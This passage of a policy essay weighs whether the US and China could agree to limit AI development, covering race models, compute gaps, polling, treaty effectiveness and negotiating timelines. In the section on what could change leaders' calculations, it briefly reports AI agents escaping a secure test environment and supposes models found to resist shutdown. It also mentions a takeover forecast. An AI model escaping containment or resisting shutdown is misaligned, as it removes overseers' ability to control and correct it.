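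*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds, more pessimistically, that players may race however large the shared catastrophe is. The two-state game gives a similar result if a second racer adds nothing to the danger. The probability of disaster is then q whether one state races or both do, so a state whose rival is racing may as well compete for the prize. A state's reason to stop therefore depends largely on whether stopping would make the world safer or only weaken that state.

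Critics of racing dispute the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that supporters of a race see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that they overestimate the prize and underestimate the dangers, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. This matters because it is not obvious that China is trying to build superintelligence as fast as it can. Its government's August 2025 AI plan concentrated on spreading AI through industry and public services. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

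All these models are also much simpler than the real choice. A government is made up of many people, and it can choose among many degrees of restraint and revise its choice every month. The models help show which beliefs an argument depends on, but they can't predict what the US or Chinese government will do.

### What each side would give up

The evidence on computing power suggests a large American lead. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (6 November 2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The supply of new chips is even more unequal. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from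 each gigabyte, for a combined advantage of roughly 200 to 1. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow to a factor of 11 by 2028 and the gap in computing power per gigabyte to widen to a factor of nine, which would still leave Nvidia about 100 times ahead.

Those ratios compare two manufacturers, and they overstate the gap between the two countries because Chinese developers also use foreign chips, whose supply depends partly on American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028. The United States could offer chips in exchange for restraint, but those chips would help China catch up if the agreement collapsed.

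A big lead could make American leaders either more or less willing to stop. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a larger lead can take more precautions and still win. But a country that expects to win would give up more in a joint halt. Suppose its advantage in compute makes an unrestrained race worth 8 to the United States and 2 to China, instead of 5 each. For any q below 0.1, the United States would then prefer the race even to an agreement that both sides were certain to keep.

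Whether each state would accept a limit would also depend on its terms. A freeze on each country's stock of chips would preserve the American lead, so China would probably refuse it. An equal cap on the size of training runs would constrain the United States more, because only its companies could easily exceed it.

The gap looks much smaller when testers compare finished models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in hacking skills at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In long simulated attacks on a computer network, it only matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI cautioned that these results do not show whether open-weight models will repeat the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

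A later test suggests that they had not yet done so. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, was well behind the leading American models at hacking (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The evaluation was preliminary and used only a few benchmarks, according to NIST.

A lead of only a few months gives an American president reason not to pause alone, because a longer pause could give the lead away. It also makes a joint pause more attractive, since the United States would have less of a lead to give up. The Decoder connects the Kimi results to allegations of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If Chinese developers rely on distillation, an American pause would slow them too, and the United States would lose less ground than the gap suggests.

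Commercial pressure makes it harder to halt training. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on AI data centres, and they need growing sales to recover the money. They could keep selling existing models during a halt, but cheaper competitors would soon catch up. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. A customer who could get similar work for less than half the price would have little reason to wait for the American company to resume training. Developers would therefore lobby hard against a limit that did not also cover their Chinese rivals.

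The leading states might accept a limit that also bound their rivals. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). We would expect this from people willing to hold back only if others did.

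### Obstacles at home

An American president who wanted a treaty would need two-thirds of the senators present to approve it, or 67 if all of them voted. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs support from both. The New START nuclear treaty with Russia had that support in 2010, and the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26. But in 1999 the nuclear test-ban treaty got only 48 votes, although polls had found that most Americans supported it.

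A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can cancel it just as easily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, left in 2020 and rejoined in 2021, and President Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025. A ratified treaty is only somewhat safer. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on six months' notice, without asking Congress. China would have to assume that any American promise might last only until the next election.

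China's legislature approves the treaties that the Communist Party's leaders want, so Xi Jinping has no comparable problem with ratification. But other countries worry that if the Chinese government broke its word, no opposition party, independent court or free press would reveal it.

Both governments would probably ask to exempt their armed forces. The Council of Europe's AI convention has a military exemption, and so does the EU's AI Act, where it does little harm because the Act deals with problems such as biased hiring software. The same exemption could defeat an agreement to stop a race, because military advantage is a large part of what the governments are racing for, and either could call its biggest training run a defence project. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work for protective purposes and has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons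 programme for years after signing it.

American companies that slow down together also risk antitrust lawsuits. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of other subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow progress, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Huamani, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, Fortune, 2026).

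The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, and four executives publicly supporting the same idea may not amount to one. If they do, the companies may not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Amodei had foreseen the problem and wrote that it would help if the government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between laboratories.

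The suit is a much smaller obstacle to an international agreement than to a voluntary slowdown. If Congress passed a law limiting training runs, companies would have to comply and would not need to agree with one another to slow down. The threat of litigation may also give companies another reason to ask for such a law.

### What the public wants

Pollsters have seldom asked about international AI rules directly, and the results depend heavily on the wording. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely American voters in June. In that survey, 55% supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it, but it was the least popular of 15 measures among both Democrats and Republicans. By comparison, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. The question about standards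 concerned allies, so we can infer little from it about support for an agreement with China.

In the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, 77% of 750 Republican voters surveyed in May supported a negotiated agreement with China and 9% opposed it. But the question described President Trump as able to "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence" and did not mention limits on American companies. A real agreement would have to include such limits, so the poll is weak evidence that Republicans would accept one.

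*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* offers better evidence that Americans don't object to international bodies as such. Its survey asked people which of six options they would trust most to manage very capable AI. Respondents preferred multinational and public-private partnerships to the alternatives, which included the US government, a private company and no oversight at all, even though they had rated American dominance in AI as very important.

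Other polls asked about safety, speed or competition with China.

- In June, 43% of 3,488 American adults told Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) that it was extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI. The figure was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats.
- In April, a majority of the American voters in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* chose stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead.
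- In a September Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind (Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).
- Later that month, 86% of American adults supported requiring developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Asked what American companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety.
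- In Britain in 2025, 74% supported making AISI a regulator, in a YouGov poll for a campaign group (ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025)). This was a question about national rules.

Support for safety rules is broad, but it weakens when a survey question mentions losing to China. The public's view of the race also differs from what the compute figures suggest. Pew found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in AI, while only 12% think the United States is. Someone who thinks China is ahead could see a joint limit as a way to hold it back, or see any delay as surrender.

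American leaders probably have room to negotiate. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But the test-ban vote shows that senators can ignore a popular treaty with little fear of voters, and none of these polls covers opinion in China.

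### What could change the calculation

A serious incident would raise leaders' estimates of the danger. The Cuban missile crisis did this in October 1962, and within ten months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The AI break-ins of summer 2026 have so far produced speeches, declarations and a warning channel between Washington and Beijing, but no limits. One likely reason is that the damage was small and the faults looked fixable. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. The pause suggests that the company expected to repair the fault and resume training. But a worse incident could make cooperation harder if one country blamed the other.

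Evidence of risk would have the most effect if the American and Chinese governments could both reproduce it, because each has reason to distrust the other's warnings. If teams in both countries separately trained the same open-weight model and each found that it resisted shutdown, neither government could easily dismiss the result as propaganda.

A reliable way to check compliance would help even if nobody's view of the danger changed. Leaders would want a much higher chance of detecting cheating than the 29% in the game, because they don't know the real payoffs and could lose a great deal by trusting a state that cheated. A successful pilot would show them how likely they were to detect it. It would probably persuade officials who already wanted an agreement but doubted it could work, though not those who expected to win the race.

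If the leading states' calculation had changed, they would start making sacrifices. China might stop one of its companies from publishing the weights of a leading model on safety grounds. The United States might let foreign monitors into a commercial data centre, or propose a limit that covered the Pentagon. Either could hold back a model that its rival could not yet match. The American order of June 2026 is weak evidence of this kind, because it kept Anthropic's models off the world market for less than three weeks. Holding one back for more than seven months would carry a real risk of losing the lead.

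## Do treaties work better than voluntary commitments, and can they come in time?

If Washington and Beijing decided restraint was in their interest, they could promise it in a joint statement within weeks or spend years negotiating a treaty. Negotiating a treaty makes sense only if it would change what the two governments do. Researchers have measured the effects of many older treaties, and the results are worse than most treaty advocates would expect.

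### What studies of treaties have found

The largest review appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 gave enough detail to combine, and that the team analysed 53 treaties. The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and migration, so the team converted each result into a common statistical score showing how clearly the effect differed from zero.

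Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their negotiators intended. It found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some treaties may have done harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child went on to have more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed for the diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring the convention.

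In treaties outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement through penalties, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference, which is discouraging for AI agreements that would rely on reporting and review alone. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also seemed to do better, which slightly favours a deal between two governments, or among twenty, over one among 193.

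Researchers found the largest effects when they measured from a treaty's signing, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from entry into force, Hoffman wrote in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. If the negotiations and publicity produce most of a treaty's effect, a voluntary political declaration might achieve much of it without the wait for ratification.

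### Why the numbers are hard to trust

States choose which treaties to join, and those that join may differ from the rest in ways that researchers can't measure. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, showed how badly this can mislead. They reran 94 statistical estimates from 16 published studies on subjects with little connection to trade, such as torture and literacy, adding membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor as a variable. Membership appeared to have a statistically significant effect about 34% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance. They found similarly high rates for the treaty on trade in endangered species, which appeared to cut infant mortality by 8%.

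This problem casts the most doubt on the evidence that trade treaties work. Countries that are ready to comply are usually the most likely to join, so the bias tends to make treaties look more effective than they are. If the bias works the same way in other fields, where no benefit was found, the true effects of treaties there are worse than the findings suggest. But the bias can also make treaties look less effective, as it would if repressive governments were especially keen to sign human rights treaties.

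Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both attract governments that already mean to comply and hold them to their promise later, when breaking it becomes tempting. They were defending a finding about an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting foreign payments. A critic's model still showed that the rule had an effect, but put it at 13 percentage points instead of 27.

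The same dispute affects the best-known arms treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 quantitative studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for selection by comparing members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year and a member 1.14%. If those rates held for ten years, about half of non-members would pursue nuclear weapons, compared with 11% of members. Some of that gap may still reflect ambitions that governments hid, but the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

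A more basic limitation for AI is that the 2022 review compared having a treaty with having none. It did not compare treaties with voluntary commitments on the same subject, so it can't show which work better.

It also doesn't settle why trade is different. One explanation is that trade partners can aim their retaliation at whoever broke the rules. If one WTO member raises a barrier, the country it harmed can bring a claim and withdraw concessions in return. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that human rights treaties don't work this way, because no government gains by mistreating its own citizens in reply. Climate treaties have a related weakness. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* argues that retaliating against a polluter by polluting more hurts everyone, whereas excluding a cheat from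 a club's benefits hurts mainly the cheat.

Countries could enforce an AI agreement by retaliating in kind or by withdrawing benefits from the violator. If the United States answered a secret Chinese training run by starting its own, it would increase the danger to every country, whereas cutting off chips or market access would mostly hurt China. An agreement enforced the second way is more likely to last, but it needs benefits that members can withdraw.

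### Four treaties compared

The table shows the number of years from each treaty's first full draft to its entry into force. For the Montreal Protocol, the count starts with the first full draft of its limits.

| Treaty | First draft to force | Verification | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 to 1970 | International inspectors, in states without the bomb | Referral to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions | Nine nuclear-armed states today; one withdrawal |
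| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969 to 1975 | None | Complaint to the Security Council | The Soviet Union secretly broke it for nearly two decades |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1972 to 1997 | Its own inspectors, who also visit private industry | Loss of voting rights; limits on chemical trade with outsiders | All declared stockpiles destroyed by 2023; Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
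| Montreal Protocol | 1983 to 1989 | National reports, which scientists can compare with measurements of the air | Trade bans on outsiders; money to help poorer members comply | About 99% of production of the listed chemicals ended |

**Nuclear weapons.** In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. No country has built one while subject to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* North Korea, the only state to withdraw, tested its first bomb three years after leaving. The comparison with AI holds for supply, since advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce and hard to make. But an AI treaty would have to restrain the leaders in AI, whereas the NPT let five states keep their weapons and put the inspections on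 everyone else. The nuclear powers' promise to work towards disarmament is the part of the NPT that has caused the most resentment.

The treaty's members still can't agree on much. Their review conference in May 2026 deadlocked over Iran, and those in 2015 and 2022 also failed (Goodman 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). The inspections continue, because the treaty doesn't depend on these conferences succeeding.

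AI research resembles biology in that the same laboratory can do permitted and forbidden work. In 2001, after more than six years of negotiation, the United States rejected a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, saying that they would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets. American AI companies could make the same objections today. But governments gave up biological weapons partly because they saw little military use for them, and no leading state takes that view of AI. President Nixon had also ended the American biological weapons programme before the convention existed.

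The Biological Weapons Convention's wording has held up better than its enforcement. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that lawyers generally read the convention as covering synthetic biology, which it never mentions, because it bans weapons by purpose. An AI treaty could likewise define what it forbids by purpose or effect and leave the FLOP limits to an annex.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for inspecting private companies. Inspectors visit more than 200 industrial sites in a normal year, and the rules let a company cover equipment or withhold papers unrelated to the treaty. American chemical manufacturers supported the convention, partly because its trade limits would have hurt them if the United States had stayed out. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect.

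But it took 25 years and succeeded at an unusual moment. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), a study of ten arms control treaties based partly on 21 interviews, calls the timing flawless. The Cold War had just ended, and generals no longer much wanted the weapons. AI is becoming more useful to armed forces every year, so waiting for a similar moment could take a very long time.

The Montreal Protocol began with 24 countries in 1987 and later grew to include every UN member (*Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*). According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, the ozone treaties help prevent two million cases of skin cancer a year. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, much as a few companies make most advanced chips. The protocol's ban on trade with non-members also gave other countries a reason to join.

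The Montreal Protocol is a poor guide to limits on AI training for two reasons. Manufacturers could sell substitutes for the chemicals it banned, but a laboratory that stops training has nothing equivalent to sell. Scientists could also detect cheating from a distance by measuring banned gases in the air, whereas a secret training run releases nothing they could measure that way. In 2018, scientists reported a rise in one banned gas, later traced much of it to eastern China, and saw emissions fall again after the Chinese authorities acted.

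### How voluntary rules became law in finance

Non-binding rules have sometimes led most countries to change their laws. Central bankers from the leading industrial countries set up the Basel Committee in 1974, after a German bank's collapse caused losses abroad. The committee has no legal authority, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted its 1988 rule that banks hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk.

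1. The committee publishes a standard that its members have agreed on by consensus.
2. Each member's regulators or legislators write it into national rules, which bind the banks.
3. Officials from other members compare those rules with the standard and publish a grade. The committee began these reviews in 2012.
4. Investors and rating agencies compare banks' capital, and a weak bank pays more to borrow. A regulator can also refuse a licence to a bank from a badly supervised country.

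American and British regulators started the process in January 1987 by agreeing on common capital rules. Other countries had to consider that these regulators might apply the rules to foreign banks in New York and London, the world's main financial centres.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, puts more direct pressure on governments. Experts from other countries read a government's laws, visit for interviews and judge whether the laws work in practice. FATF publishes their findings and puts countries with serious failings on a "grey list". Banks elsewhere then ask more questions about payments from those countries, or refuse them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that listing cuts the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. Pakistan, on the list from 2018 to 2022, passed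 a series of laws to get off it.

Neither system can do much to make a large power comply. In 2014 Basel's reviewers gave the EU's capital rules the second-worst of four grades, and the EU kept some of its exceptions for years. Complying with the rules doesn't guarantee safety. The British bank Northern Rock comfortably met its capital requirements in the summer of 2007, weeks before its customers queued to withdraw their money.

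Without outside pressure, voluntary rules can have almost no effect. The World Health Organization adopted a code in 2010 to discourage rich countries from recruiting doctors and nurses from poor ones. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews with informed people in four rich countries. Both eleven months and four years after the code was adopted, most said it had not significantly changed policy.

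Mark Carney's proposed body for technology stability would need AI developers to fear losing business, much as banks do. A bank that loses access to dollars is in trouble within days, whereas an AI developer with a bad grade would probably keep most of its customers. Governments could put some pressure on badly graded developers by refusing to buy from them, and insurers could charge them more. Cloud companies could require a certificate before renting out very large clusters, although several of them also develop frontier models or invest in companies that do. The financial systems also had the power of the United States behind them from the start, and no AI body outside Washington has that.

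### How well companies kept the Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are the best test so far of voluntary rules for advanced AI. Sixteen companies made them in Seoul, and four more joined later. The companies promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what they would do if a threshold was reached. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. They agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025.

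Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still not published a frontier safety policy by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This was the easiest of their promises to check, and nobody penalised them for breaking it.

The frameworks that did appear were mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), a report from the safety organisation SaferAI, graded 12 of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

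| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest company (Anthropic) | 34% |
| Median | 18% |
| Lowest company (Cohere) | 8% |
| A company that copied the best practice on every criterion | 54% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, so an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken a commitment. Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation.

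These grades measure what companies wrote, and a company might behave better or worse than its document. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmark is demanding for such a young industry. The 54% is harder to excuse, because it consists entirely of practices that at least one competitor had already adopted.

Companies scored higher on their earlier promises to the White House, made in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, all scored at least 66%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The two studies used different criteria, so they don't show that companies took Seoul less seriously. Forum members may have scored higher because belonging to the association helped, or only because the largest companies had more staff to write reports.

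### Negotiating time and AI forecasts

If governments proposed a first draft of an AI treaty in January 2027, the treaty would take effect in mid-2031 at the pace of the NPT, in autumn 2032 at the pace of the Biological Weapons Convention or the Montreal Protocol, and in 2052 at the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Montreal Protocol took effect 25 months after its final round of talks opened in December 1986. At that pace, an AI treaty whose final round opened in January 2027 would take effect in early 2029.

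Some forecasters think that would be too late. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By then, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it. The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping with the work.

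Their forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In February, two of them measured progress at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. At that rate, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would have come between late 2027 and mid-2029 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*).

Others expect shorter or longer timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. The resilience advocates Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect slow institutions to delay AI's effects.

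Recent experience modestly favours the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But those forecasts mostly concerned the near future, and accurate forecasts of next year's models are weak evidence about when AI will replace researchers altogether.

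If AI reaches that point in 2027, no treaty that follows the usual process will be in force by then. If Patel is right, a treaty completed as quickly as the Montreal Protocol would take effect perhaps a year before superintelligence, and inspectors would still need working equipment. If the sceptics are right, governments have time to negotiate properly.

In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the partial ban on nuclear tests in under two weeks, and it took effect that October. But the three countries had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and leaving out underground tests spared them the dispute over inspections. Bennett found that most arms treaties follow years or decades of preparation, and that governments finish them when political circumstances suddenly allow it. That is a good reason to draft an AI treaty and test its verification methods now, even though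 no leading government is ready to sign.

### Designs that save time

In a framework treaty, governments first agree on general aims, definitions and regular meetings, then add specific limits in later protocols. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol. An AI framework could start with incident reporting and shared definitions, and leave limits on training to a protocol.

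Agreeing on a framework treaty first saves time only if the protocol follows quickly. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty took effect in 2005, but its protocol on smuggling was not adopted until 2012 and took effect in 2018 (*The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*). A framework can also let governments appear to act while they avoid the harder commitments.

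States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally, before it formally takes effect. The main world trade agreement operated this way from 1948 until the WTO replaced it in the 1990s. Syria agreed to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally in September 2013, and inspectors arrived on 1 October, two weeks before the convention formally took effect for Syria. The signatories of the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is still waiting for ratifications, could have done the same. A state can normally end provisional application by giving notice, so provisional application suits reporting and inspections better than limits that a rival could exploit by leaving suddenly. An American president could apply only the parts of a treaty that existing US law allowed.

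A treaty can state its duties in the main text and put the numbers in an annex that a technical body can update. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its existing limits by majority vote. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) calls this way of improving a modest agreement "start and strengthen". If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIV*, from MIRI's earlier draft treaty, would instead let a change recommended by the executive council pass unless a member rejected it within 90 days.

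The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. After the March 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, members added the family of nerve agents used there to the convention's lists, but the change did not take effect until June 2020. Even 90 days may be too long for a compute limit. If training efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 24% during the 90 days members have to object, and if efficiency rises tenfold each year, it falls by about 43%. A safer annex would let the technical body lower the limit at once and give members 90 days to reverse it.

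### Are soft rules hardening into law or replacing it?

The Seoul commitments have already started to acquire legal force. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

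The first fine would be good evidence of hardening, especially if a court upheld it. Another sign would be a rise in the median framework score from 18% towards 54% while these laws were in force, which would probably mean the laws were making companies' commitments more specific. If the score fell, companies might be promising less to protect themselves, an obvious risk when a law punishes them for breaking their own rules. It would also be evidence of hardening if several countries wrote the same definition of a serious incident into law, or if a government changed its law in response to a bad grade in a peer review by its allies.

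Soft rules would be replacing law if a government cited a voluntary accord as its reason for dropping a bill, or if companies kept weakening their frameworks without consequences. The six companies' September accord with the White House is a test of this, because Congress could turn its promises into legal duties or treat them as a reason to do nothing. Britain's Manchester Compact will be a similar test in 2027. A text that set a date for negotiating a binding duty to report incidents would be a step towards law, while one that only repeated the Paris promises would suggest that declarations were replacing it.
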